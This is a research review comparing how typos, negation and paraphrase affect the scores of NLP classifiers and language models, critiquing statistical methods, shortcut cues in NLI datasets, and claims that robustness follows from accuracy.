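Some robustness studies now report paired intervals. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a paired bootstrap and reports that typing errors and similar noise lower the decision model Jev's score by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis give bootstrap intervals over items and train each encoder with three seeds.

Other papers report intervals for the scores but not for the drop. Ming and colleagues report a clean F1 of 0.668 (0.665 to 0.670) and an attacked F1 of 0.573 (0.569 to 0.576) for their existing classifier. Readers can get a cautious interval for the drop by subtracting opposite ends of these two intervals, which gives 8.9 to 10.1 points. The same method gives 6.0 to 7.3 points for the version trained with masking. The two ranges don't overlap, so the advantage of masking on this test set is unlikely to be due to chance in which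 articles were sampled.

Their significance tests are less convincing. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and ran a t-test on the results as though these were 1,000 separate observations. With enough samples, this makes almost any difference significant. By this test, masking improves clean micro F1 with p < 0.001, although the scores with and without masking both round to 0.668.

Comparing two classifiers' drops requires an interval for the difference between them. In the French results, Qwen3-32B's drop was 0.68 points (0.00 to 1.37), an interval that overlaps Qwen3-8B's. But even if we treat the two drops as independent, their difference of 1.11 points has an interval of about 0.1 to 2.1, which excludes zero. Overlapping intervals therefore don't prove that two classifiers are equally robust.

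Studies that test many models and attacks will also find some "significant" drops by chance. Yu and colleagues report 12 drops in accuracy, five of them with intervals that exclude zero. Only two of the drops remained significant after they corrected for all 48 tests in the same analysis.

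## Which of the three attacks lowers scores most?

Studies disagree about which attack lowers scores most. In the stance study by Schiller and colleagues, spelling errors lowered both classifiers' scores the most and paraphrases the least. In other studies, negation or replacing words with synonyms has the largest effect. One reason is that "negation attack" can mean either adding a tautology such as "and false is not true" or negating the sentence itself, which can change its correct label.

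### Fine-tuned encoders

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, reran the NLI attacks of Naik and colleagues on three large encoders. These are the accuracies on familiar genres, with relative drops in brackets:

| Encoder | Clean | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" | One spelling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
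| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 64.3% (29%) | 59.0% (34%) | 85.3% (5%) |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 71.0% (20%) | 60.0% (33%) | 83.5% (6%) |
| BERT | 86.0% | 61.2% (29%) | 57.3% (33%) | 79.5% (8%) |

The added negation lowered scores four to seven times as much as a spelling error, but the negation words explain only part of this drop. The control phrase, "and true is true", caused 62% of XLNet's loss, 83% of RoBERTa's and 86% of BERT's. The position of the phrase mattered more than its length. Each encoder lost less than 3% of its score when five copies followed the premise. When Aspillaga and colleagues added more copies to the hypothesis, XLNet's accuracy rose again, almost to its level on the original text.

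Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, found a very different order of attacks. They negated the sentences themselves, corrected the labels where the meaning had changed and discarded texts that no longer made sense. They checked the synonym replacements in the same way. The table gives the points lost, averaged over BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, with at most one change per text. "Random typos" is the average for five kinds of one-letter error, and "common misspellings" come from a list on Wikipedia.

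| Task | Random typos | Common misspellings | Synonyms | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 14.2 | 31.7 | 21.3 | 2.2 |
| Sentiment | 15.8 | 29.2 | 21.2 | 9.5 |
| Named entities | 10.7 | 21.3 | 18.7 | 7.3 |
| Sentence similarity | 9.7 | 14.6 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Question answering | 11.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 7.5 |

Negation lowers scores least on four of the five tasks, partly because it often has little effect on the right answer. For example, the answer to "What planet is not known as the 'red' planet?" is still a planet, so the question type stays the same. On sentence similarity, where negation does affect the right answer, it lowers scores more than a random typo does.

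Where spelling attacks rank depends on the kind of error. Random typos lower scores less than synonyms do on every task, while common misspellings lower them more. Moradi and Samwald do not explain why common misspellings do more damage than random typos, even though the misspellings are more likely to have appeared in an encoder's training data.

The drops for synonyms and negation may also be inaccurate, because they compare clean scores from the full test sets with attacked scores from 200 hand-checked items per dataset. If those items were easier than average, the drops are too small, and if they were harder, the drops are too large.

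### Changes to the instruction

*PromptRobust* ranks attacks on large language models, but Zhu and colleagues altered only the instructions, not the texts to be classified. Replacing words in the instructions with similar ones lowered performance by 31% to 33% on average. Instructions translated into English from six other languages lowered it by 22%, typing errors by 17% to 21%, and added tautologies by 11%.

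These figures come from altered instructions, so they can't be compared with drops from altered texts. A misspelt film review affects one answer, whereas a misspelt instruction applies to every review in the test and could spoil all the answers. Zhu and colleagues also searched for damaging changes, which took about 100 passes through the data for each altered instruction. The 11% figure doesn't measure the effect of negation, because two of the three tautologies contained no negation word.

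Adding three worked examples reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%. The examples probably show the model what to do even when the wording of the instruction is damaged. They might not help in the same way if the text to be classified were damaged instead.

### Negation, rewriting and typos in FLUKE

In FLUKE, Otmakhova and colleagues compared many kinds of alteration on the same six tasks, with about 100 items per alteration for each task. They tested three fine-tuned models (BERT, GPT-2 and T5), three ordinary large language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and two reasoning models (GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1), which work through a problem before answering.

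Their measure, U, is the percentage of items on which the answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The absolute drop can therefore never be larger than U, but may be much smaller.

FLUKE has no general paraphrase test. The closest are rewriting a text in casual English and changing an active sentence to a passive one. These are the average values of U, over all eight models for the first four tasks and over the five large language models for the last two:

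| Task | Spelling | Active to passive | Casual rewriting | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2.1% | 6.8% | 5.5% | 19.1% |
| Contradictions in dialogue | 4.5% | 6.6% | 7.2% | 30.0% |
| Pronoun reference | 5.5% | 26.2% | 15.8% | 24.4% |
| Named entities | 5.0% | 7.7% | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| Maths problems | 0.8% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 12.8% |
| Following instructions | 5.8% | 9.8% | 11.0% | 23.2% |

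All three fluent changes affect more answers than spelling errors do on every task. Of the four changes, negation has the largest effect on four tasks, but the passive voice has a slightly larger effect on pronoun reference. The differences on named entities are small, and the 8.8% is doubtful because the published results for casual rewriting on the three fine-tuned models are identical to those for changing a text's length, including the confidence intervals. Somebody probably copied the wrong rows.

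The negation results measure something different from the effect of an added tautology. Otmakhova and colleagues score the models against the updated labels, so a model often has to detect the negation and change its answer. A model that ignored the word "not" would do badly on this test but would be unaffected by the tautology "and false is not true".

Some apparent failures may be disagreements over the new labels. Annotators were shown "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as an example of a negative review, with a note that its sentiment was "a bit vague". Among negated items, they agreed least on contradictions in dialogue, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39 (1 is perfect agreement). This is also the classification task with the highest U for negation.

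The maths results are less open to this objection because the answers can be calculated. In one problem, "one-fourth of the boys are on varsity" became "are not on varsity", which changes the solution. GPT-5 had a U of 7% on negated problems, while the three ordinary language models had 15% to 18%. Otmakhova and colleagues attribute the failures to memorised solutions. The negated problems could also be harder, and testing the models on newly written problems would help to separate the two explanations.

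### Do larger models and reasoning help?

Otmakhova and colleagues ran three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the maths problems:

| Alteration | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Casual rewriting | 16% | 6% | 6% |
| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |

Increasing model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters removed most of the sensitivity to spelling but only about a fifth of the sensitivity to negation. The largest model did no better than the middle-sized one on any of the three attacks. Each test had 100 items, so the small differences mean little, but the contrast between spelling and negation at 70B is clear.

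Larger models' advantage against spelling attacks may not extend to other tasks. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between model size and robustness to typos on several multiple-choice benchmarks. On one of them, a Gemma model with only 2 billion parameters scored higher with typos than without.

The results for reasoning models are mixed. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed fewer answers than the ordinary models on negated maths problems. On named entities, DeepSeek R1 had an average U of 13.0% over all the alterations, about twice that of the ordinary models. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less robust on some tasks.

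Random variation could explain part of that. The ordinary models ran at temperature 0, which makes answers nearly repeatable, while the reasoning models ran at temperature 1. U includes any changes that this randomness causes. DeepSeek R1's U on named entities was at least 8.2% for all 17 alterations, as one would expect if many of its answers varied even without an alteration.

In a different test, Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning before answering. Its accuracy improved, but its average drop under typos, deleted common words and extra spaces shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

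### Paraphrase against surface noise

Ackerman and colleagues compared paraphrases with what they call superficial changes, a mixture of typos, altered capitals, missing punctuation and extra spaces. These are the accuracies of Llama3-Instruct 70B:

| Dataset | Clean | Superficial changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (factual questions) | 37% | 32% | 34% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 89% | 88% | 85% |
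| SIGA (abusive statements) | 80% | 79% | 77% |

On PopQA, the superficial changes lower the score by 5 points and the paraphrases by only 3, although the paper reports that paraphrases cause the larger drop on all three datasets. That claim is correct for the paper's undirected measure, which counts gains as well as losses and is higher for paraphrases on every dataset. Paraphrases therefore changed the model's answers more, without always making them worse.

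The result for SIGA is also uncertain. Accuracy seems to fall by 3 points, yet the average directional change per statement is 0.00. Perhaps some statements had no paraphrases, and the model was already less accurate on the original versions of those that did. The apparent drop would then come from comparing different sets of statements.

In *Brittlebench*, by contrast, Romanou and colleagues found that surface noise was more harmful than paraphrasing for all eight models they tested. The table gives the absolute drops, in points, for five of them on multiple-choice questions:

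| Model | Changes to words and spacing | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the largest drop within a group of attacks, averaged over six benchmarks. The first group also includes deleting common words and merging or splitting words, so the gap reflects more than the difference between spelling and paraphrase. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, is the only model that lost much from paraphrases. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

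Other studies also find that model-written paraphrases do little harm. *Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) reports that its fine-tuned classifiers withstood paraphrases by GPT-3.5. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a language model that marks students' answers. Paraphrasing the answers had a negligible or slightly positive effect, typos lowered performance, and synonym replacements lowered it most. But the researchers examined two answers counted as wrongly rejected after a synonym replacement and found that the new word could change the meaning or spoil the grammar, so the model may have been right to mark such answers down.

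The same spelling attack can affect similar models very differently. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 500 requests to a voice assistant in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*. Typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, at 71.8%, but fell 11.7 points to 60.1%. That put it just below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had started at 62.4%. These results come from a single random set of typos, so the exact order of the models may not hold.

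In the same study, converting the requests to lower case produced a drop of exactly 0.0 points for each of the 28 models with a clean accuracy above 30%. The requests were therefore probably in lower case already. If so, the result does not show whether the models are robust to changes in capitalisation.

### Why spelling errors lower scores

Most language models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single piece, but a misspelt one is split into several. Schiller and colleagues show that BERT splits "esaier" into "esa" and "##ier", where "##" marks the continuation of a word. Neither piece is closely related to "easier", the word that showed the writer's support for a longer school day. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* also predicts that errors such as "porblem" will break a word into rare fragments.

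Moradi and Samwald's results give this explanation some support. They also tested ELMo, an older model that builds its representation of a word from individual letters. Under random typos, ELMo lost fewer points than the three newer encoders on all five tasks, for example 7.0 against 14.2 on question type. ELMo differs from them in other ways, and its clean scores are lower, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of splitting words.

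Changing the case of letters is another useful check because it leaves the spelling intact and hardly changes the meaning for a human reader. It lowered BERT's score on question-type classification by 12.1 points, nearly as much as a random typo did. The version of BERT tested distinguishes capitals from small letters, so it processes "OCTOPUS" and "octopus" as different tokens.

### Why negation lowers scores

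The usual explanation for why an added negation lowers scores is that the classifier has learned to connect "not" with one label, which in NLI would be "contradiction". Schiller and colleagues suspect this shortcut in the stance datasets.

The errors that Aspillaga and colleagues counted fit this explanation no better than those in the original NLI test. On the negation set, BERT's and XLNet's errors were mainly entailment pairs labeled as neutral, while RoBERTa's were mainly neutral pairs labeled as entailment.

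BERT and XLNet may instead have reacted to words in the hypothesis that had no counterpart in the premise. Adding information to a hypothesis often does make it neutral, and the control phrase produced the same kind of error. This does not explain RoBERTa's errors, or why extra copies of the phrase restored XLNet's accuracy.

When researchers negate the sentence itself, models typically seem to fail by responding too little to the negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, which made the original answer unsuitable. When models had answered the original prompt correctly, they changed their answer to the negated one in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. They were less likely to change it if the original answer was also the one they gave most often to negated prompts. A strong preference for one answer can therefore hide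 or exaggerate a model's ability to handle negation.

### Why paraphrases lower scores

A paraphrase can remove the words that a classifier relies on. In an example from Moradi and Samwald, RoBERTa correctly labelled a question about the diameter of a golf ball as a request for a distance. After a program replaced "diameter" with "diam" and "golf" with "golf game", RoBERTa labelled the question as a request for a definition. The word "diameter" was probably a strong clue, but "diam" is an odd substitute, so the error may come from the poor synonym as much as from the lost clue.

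Models can also use word order as a cue. Changing "Billy beat Tommy" to "Tommy was beaten by Billy" keeps the meaning but reverses the order of the names. In FLUKE's pronoun task, such changes affected 35% to 41% of the fine-tuned models' answers but only 9.5% of GPT-5's. The fine-tuned models may have learned to choose a name partly by its position.

This evidence is indirect. A better test would compare paraphrases that keep the likely cue word with paraphrases that replace it, changing about the same number of words in both. If scores drop because cue words are lost, only the paraphrases that replace them should lower scores much. This explanation would also account for the small effect of many model-written paraphrases, which often keep the key words.

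### How far any ranking holds

Two of these studies tested fine-tuned BERT classifiers on film reviews from the same collection, with opposite results for spelling and negation. Moradi and Samwald found that a random typo lowered the score by 15.3 points and a negation by 7.6. In FLUKE, spelling errors affected 4.0% of BERT's answers and negations 22.9%. Because U is an upper limit on the absolute drop, spelling errors in FLUKE lowered the score by at most 4 points, about a quarter of the drop in the earlier study. The two teams used different sizes of BERT, different samples and different ways of making the errors, any of which could have contributed to the difference in results.

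The ranking of attacks can also change with their strength. In Moradi and Samwald's results, changing one character lowered BERT's score by an average of 13.5 points over the five tasks, and changing one word lowered it by 9.9. Changing up to four words lowered it by 14.6 points, more than changing a single character did. Paraphrases also vary in strength. *perturber* (2026), a tool for altering texts, lets users choose the language for back-translation because a more distant language moves the text further from the original.

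Synonym and negation attacks tend to look more harmful than they are when nobody checks whether the labels still fit. Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to judge unfiltered texts with deleted words, synonyms, negations or changed word order. On average, people judged that 39% still made sense and matched the original label, 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. When the changes were expected to preserve the meaning, as all the spelling errors were, 94% of the texts were still understandable and meant the same.

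Some narrower conclusions are safer. Paraphrases written by a language model usually lower scores only slightly, although GPT-5 lost 5.7 points. Large models that handle typos well still make many mistakes when a negation changes the right answer. Adding tautologies sharply lowered the scores of fine-tuned NLI encoders, but most of the drop came from the extra words, so it should not count as evidence that negation is the hardest of the three attacks.

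## Does a small drop show that a classifier understands the text?

A small drop shows that one kind of alteration barely lowered a classifier's score. The alteration preserves the text's meaning but may also preserve a shortcut, so the classifier could have relied on either.

An invented NLI item has the premise "The museum opens at nine on Sundays" and the hypothesis "The museum is never open on Sundays". The correct label is contradiction. A classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "never" gets this item right without comparing the sentences. It would still be right if an attack misspelt "museum", so its drop would be zero.

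### Removing the words a reader needs

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for shortcuts by deleting every noun from NLI items. The museum item would become "The opens at nine on" and "The is never open on". A reader can't tell from these fragments whether one sentence contradicts the other, but has good reason to guess that it does because of the word "never".

The researchers compared MNLI with ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer such cues. The table shows how much of its above-chance score each system kept when the text had no nouns. For language models that returned answer scores, the figures use centred accuracy.

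| System | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43% | 38% |

The systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but 14% to 29% on ANLI. The two sizes of OLMo 3 differ by no more than 5 points on either dataset. Only Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept similar shares on both. It is a single model tested on 400 items per task, so other reasoning models may not show the same pattern.

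### Memorised items or shortcuts?

MNLI is old and widely copied, so language models may have seen its items in training and recognised them even without the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked this in three ways:

- They hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. When the word appeared nowhere else in the item, the model restored 29% of the words in MNLI and 27% to 34% in the three rounds of ANLI.
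- They measured how probable two models found the least likely words in each item, since familiar text should surprise a model less. OLMo 3 32B found the first two rounds of ANLI more familiar than MNLI, while Qwen3.8-27B showed no such pattern.
- They searched OLMo's public training data for 13-word sequences from the items. They found 71% to 72% of the premises in the first two rounds of ANLI, but only 21% of those in MNLI. They found at most 4% of the longer hypotheses in either dataset.

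The models therefore seem at least as familiar with ANLI's source texts as with MNLI's, yet their performance drops more on ANLI. The researchers also compared items whose premises appeared in the training data with the rest. Seven of the 80 comparisons had 95% intervals that excluded zero, with differences in both directions, and chance alone would produce about four such intervals.

These checks can't rule out memorisation. The search finds only exact copies, and it used OLMo 2's training data because there was no index for OLMo 3 yet. The hosted models' training data is not public.

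To test for shortcuts, the researchers trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses. It scored 54% on MNLI, where random guessing would score 33%, and 42% to 43% on ANLI. They called the items it classified correctly "easy". When they deleted the nouns from MNLI, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the rest. When they deleted the whole premise, it lost 18.1 points less on the easy items.

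Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes function words such as "not" and "never", reversed the pattern. The two OLMo models and Qwen3.8-27B lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy items. The museum item would become "museum opens Sundays" and "museum is Sundays", which removes the contradiction. The hosted models did not show this pattern on MNLI, and GPT-4o lost more on the easy items when the nouns were missing. The evidence for shortcuts on MNLI itself is therefore much stronger for the open models.

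### Newly written items

For a more direct test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models wrote MNLI-style hypotheses for 168 items and hypotheses without MNLI's best-known cues for another 148. The remaining 52 items pair sentences from different versions of the same article. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only the items where every label matched the intended one.

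Negation words appear in 39% of the contradictions in the MNLI-style items and in none of the cue-free ones. The two styles gave opposite results depending on which words were missing:

| Words removed | Above-chance score kept, MNLI-style items | Above-chance score kept, cue-free items |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free items when the nouns were missing. When the function words were missing, all seven models that took that test kept more on the cue-free items. Memorisation can't explain this pattern. Some of the differences are small, though. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 53% on the MNLI-style items and 49% on the cue-free items, while Qwen3.8-27B kept 72% and 47%. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, and most items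 had only one annotator.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness on familiar NLI benchmarks reveals more about the benchmark than about the model. Their results support this when words are deleted, but cues in function words don't explain the whole difference between the datasets. With only nouns and verbs left, the six models with published figures kept 30% to 38% on MNLI and 8% to 25% on ANLI. MNLI may have other cues, such as words shared by the two sentences, and ANLI is also harder for most of the systems.

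The results also do not show that the models fail to understand complete sentences. All eight scored between 93% and 98% on the unaltered cue-free items. A model that can guess the label from part of a text may still use the whole text when it is available.

Prior knowledge can also keep a score high. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, the biomedical collection, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passage. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer, so the models were probably using medical knowledge from training. If they don't need the passage, a small drop after someone misspells or paraphrases it is weak evidence of how well they read it.

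### When a stable answer is a mistake

A classifier should keep its answer when an alteration, such as a typo, preserves the correct label, and change it when the correct label changes. If an alteration removes the information needed to decide, for example by deleting the nouns, a confident answer has no good basis, and stability is a warning sign even when the answer matches the old label.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a classifier "fickle" if it changes its answer when it shouldn't and "obstinate" if it keeps its answer when it should change. In one of their examples, the premise is about employers who are still driving. When an attack replaced "Employers" with "employee" in the hypothesis, BERT still answered "entailment" with 99.5% confidence.

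Training a classifier to keep its prediction when a change preserves the correct label can also make it more likely to keep its prediction when the label should change. Chen and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with words randomly replaced by synonyms. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but the success rate of antonym attacks, which are meant to change the correct label, rose from 56% to 63%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 84%. A report that gave only clean accuracy and the drop under synonym attacks would show a clear improvement but not the increased vulnerability to antonym attacks.

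Not every antonym changes the label, so the rates for antonym attacks are approximate. The trade-off is also partly avoidable. When the researchers trained BERT on both kinds of change, synonym attacks succeeded about 26% of the time and antonym attacks about 35%. Both rates were lower than with ordinary training.

### Does robustness follow from accuracy?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues are more optimistic about stable answers. They argue that a model becomes robust once it masters a task, so researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately. Their models' average accuracy ranged from 45% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 97% on IMDB, a set of film reviews.

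The 24 versions of each item combined two wordings of the prompt, two numbers of worked examples, three random noise conditions (one with no noise) and two temperature settings. An item counted as consistent only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency, and consistency rose by about 1.05 points for each extra point of accuracy.

Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because a model with near-perfect accuracy must be consistent. If a model averages 99% accuracy over the 24 versions of each item, it makes an average of 0.24 errors per item. Even if every error fell on a different item, the model would get 76% of the items right all 24 times. This guaranteed minimum is 28% at 97% accuracy, and below about 96% accuracy it is zero.

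The researchers used a random baseline to allow for this. It assumes that a model is equally likely to be right on every item and every version, so a model with 97% accuracy would get all 24 versions right for 0.97²⁴, or 48%, of the items. A model with 80% accuracy would do so for less than 1%. On IMDB, the baseline was 33% to 54%, while the models' actual consistency was 81% to 94%.

The baseline is easy to beat, because an obviously positive review is easy to classify in all 24 versions and an ambiguous one may be hard in all of them. Any model whose errors cluster on hard reviews will beat it. The result shows that errors do cluster, but not that accuracy causes robustness.

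The 92.4% also comes from comparing datasets that differ greatly in difficulty, so it is less informative about two models with similar accuracy on one dataset. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but their consistency was 78% and 56%. Each dataset had only 100 sampled items, so the uncertainty is large. Treating the two results as independent gives a 95% interval of about 9 to 35 points for the 22-point difference, and even a 9-point difference would matter to someone choosing between the models.

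Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite further support from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, whose robustness measure depends on how little the score for each item varies. But if a model nearly always fails, its score can't fall much. On FinQA, one of ToRR's datasets, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest performance of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest robustness, at 63%.

The study also tested a narrow range of alterations. It paraphrased the prompt for each dataset rather than the individual texts, and no alteration added a negation or a spelling error. The researchers excluded strong adversarial attacks and closed models, and warn that their conclusions may not extend to either.

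Romanou and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, calling robustness "a distinct axis of model behavior" that average performance cannot reveal. They split the variation in whether each model answered correctly into differences in difficulty between items and differences between wordings of the same item. Wording accounted for about half of the variation in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. They ran each test once, so some of that share may be randomness in the models' answers.

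The two findings are more compatible than they seem. When answers are marked right or wrong, their total variance is a × (1 − a), where a is the average accuracy. This is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and about 0.03 at 97%. If wording accounts for half the variance in both cases, the more accurate model still changes far fewer answers. Accuracy can therefore predict how often answers change even when wording is a major cause of the changes that remain.

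Average accuracy can stay the same while a model's performance on individual questions changes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put a long string of meaningless made-up words before each question in MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. gpt-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but only because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. After a correction for random variation, its chance of answering a given question correctly moved up or down by an average of 4.3 points. The same measure was 2.4 points for gpt-5.5 and 5.9 for gemini-3.1-flash-lite, although their accuracies without the added words were similar, at 80.2% and 81.7%.

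Paraphrasing can also change many individual results while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) graded answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They compared GPT-3.5's grade on each original question with its most common grade over all the wordings. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, but the grade differed for 16.5% of the questions. The researchers made the models' answers repeatable, so the changes came from the wording rather than from random sampling.

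Their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, seem to contradict the idea that mastering a task makes a model robust. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original problems and averaged 89.7% over all the wordings. Some of that loss may come from faulty paraphrases, because human judges agreed that only 92% to 98% of sampled pairs, depending on the dataset, were versions of the same question. Taking the most common answer for each problem brought accuracy back to 93.6%, as we would expect if only a few wordings of each problem led to wrong answers.

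The link with accuracy may disappear when an alteration changes the evidence. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks that depend on reading a chart, then replaced the chart with a misleading one. Accuracy with normal charts had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the share of previously solved tasks that agents could still solve. Even the best agents failed about 40% of the tasks they had solved before. Misleading charts are very different from typos, so this result limits the claim by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues but doesn't refute it.

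A model's accuracy on different tasks gives a reasonable first estimate of how stable it will be on one compared with another. Accuracy can't replace a robustness test when two models have similar accuracy, or when the expected alterations are harsher than changes to the prompt.

### Different tests, different verdicts

A classifier can pass one robustness test and fail another, as Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) found in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. They fine-tuned 19 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. These models are now old, but the disagreement between the tests is still instructive.

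The researchers first tested the models on data from sources that were not in the training data. For 14 combinations of training and test data, at least one model scored above 90% on its original source and lost no more than 3 points on the new one, so the problem looked solved by this test.

They then used CheckList, a collection of simple tests of basic skills such as handling negation or synonyms. When deciding whether two questions were duplicates, every model scored above 89% on the standard test, but accuracy on CheckList was as low as 51%. Models also had trouble with contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical items with different correct labels. Flan-T5-11B answered the original items correctly much more often than it answered every item in a group correctly.

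Search-based attacks, by contrast, exaggerated the classifier's weakness. One attack appeared to succeed on 94.9% of the MNLI items that GPT2-XL had classified correctly. The figure fell to 6% when Gupta and colleagues counted only altered texts for which the original label was still correct and which got past a program trained to detect attacks. For three of the five attacks, the original label was no longer correct for about 40% of the altered MNLI items. GPT-4 made these label judgements, with an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%.

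Comparing robustness tests is difficult because a better model usually does better on all of them. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) addresses this by predicting each score on unfamiliar data from the model's score on familiar data, then correlating the prediction errors across test sets. The same method would suit attack sets. If classifiers that do better than predicted under typos also do so under paraphrases, the two tests probably measure something in common. If not, a small drop on one is poor evidence about the other.

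### Tests that separate understanding from shortcuts

If the labels are right and the clean score is well above chance, a small drop suggests that the classifier's overall score will stay about the same on similar texts with similar alterations. It doesn't show that the individual answers stay the same, that other attacks would lower the score just as little, or that the classifier used the meaning of the text.

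More varied versions of the museum item would help answer that last question. The premise is still "The museum opens at nine on Sundays", and the last column shows the answers of a classifier that looks only for the word "never".

| Version | Hypothesis | Correct label | Answer based on "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The museum is never open on Sundays | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Spelling error | The musuem is never open on Sundays | Contradiction | Contradiction |
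| Nouns removed (also from the premise) | The is never open on | Cannot be determined | Contradiction |
| Label changed | The museum is never closed all day on Sundays | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Cue removed | The museum is closed on Sundays | Contradiction | A guess |

The spelling error can't show that this classifier doesn't understand the text. Removing the nouns shows that the item can be guessed from a cue, but a model that understands the full sentences might make the same guess when the nouns are missing. This test is therefore most useful for checking the dataset. A classifier trained only on the hypotheses can be used for the same check, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recommend publishing such an analysis with any robustness result on NLI.

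Items whose label should change are a better test of the classifier itself, because keeping the old answer is a mistake. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests whether models that judge an inference correctly can still do so when the question is negated. Accuracy differed greatly between negation with the word "not" and negation with a prefix, although the meaning was the same. Success with one form of negation is therefore weak evidence that a model handles negation in general, so these items need several wordings.

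The last part of the set is newly written items without the usual cues, which test whether the classifier can do the task when neither memory nor a known shortcut can help. Each should be paired with a new item that has the cue and is similar in length and difficulty, so that a difference in scores is easier to interpret. Several people should label each item. The volunteers who labelled the new NLI items took a median of 21 seconds per item, so three labels for each of 300 items would take about five hours of work. The items also need to stay private, because a later model could learn them from a public copy.
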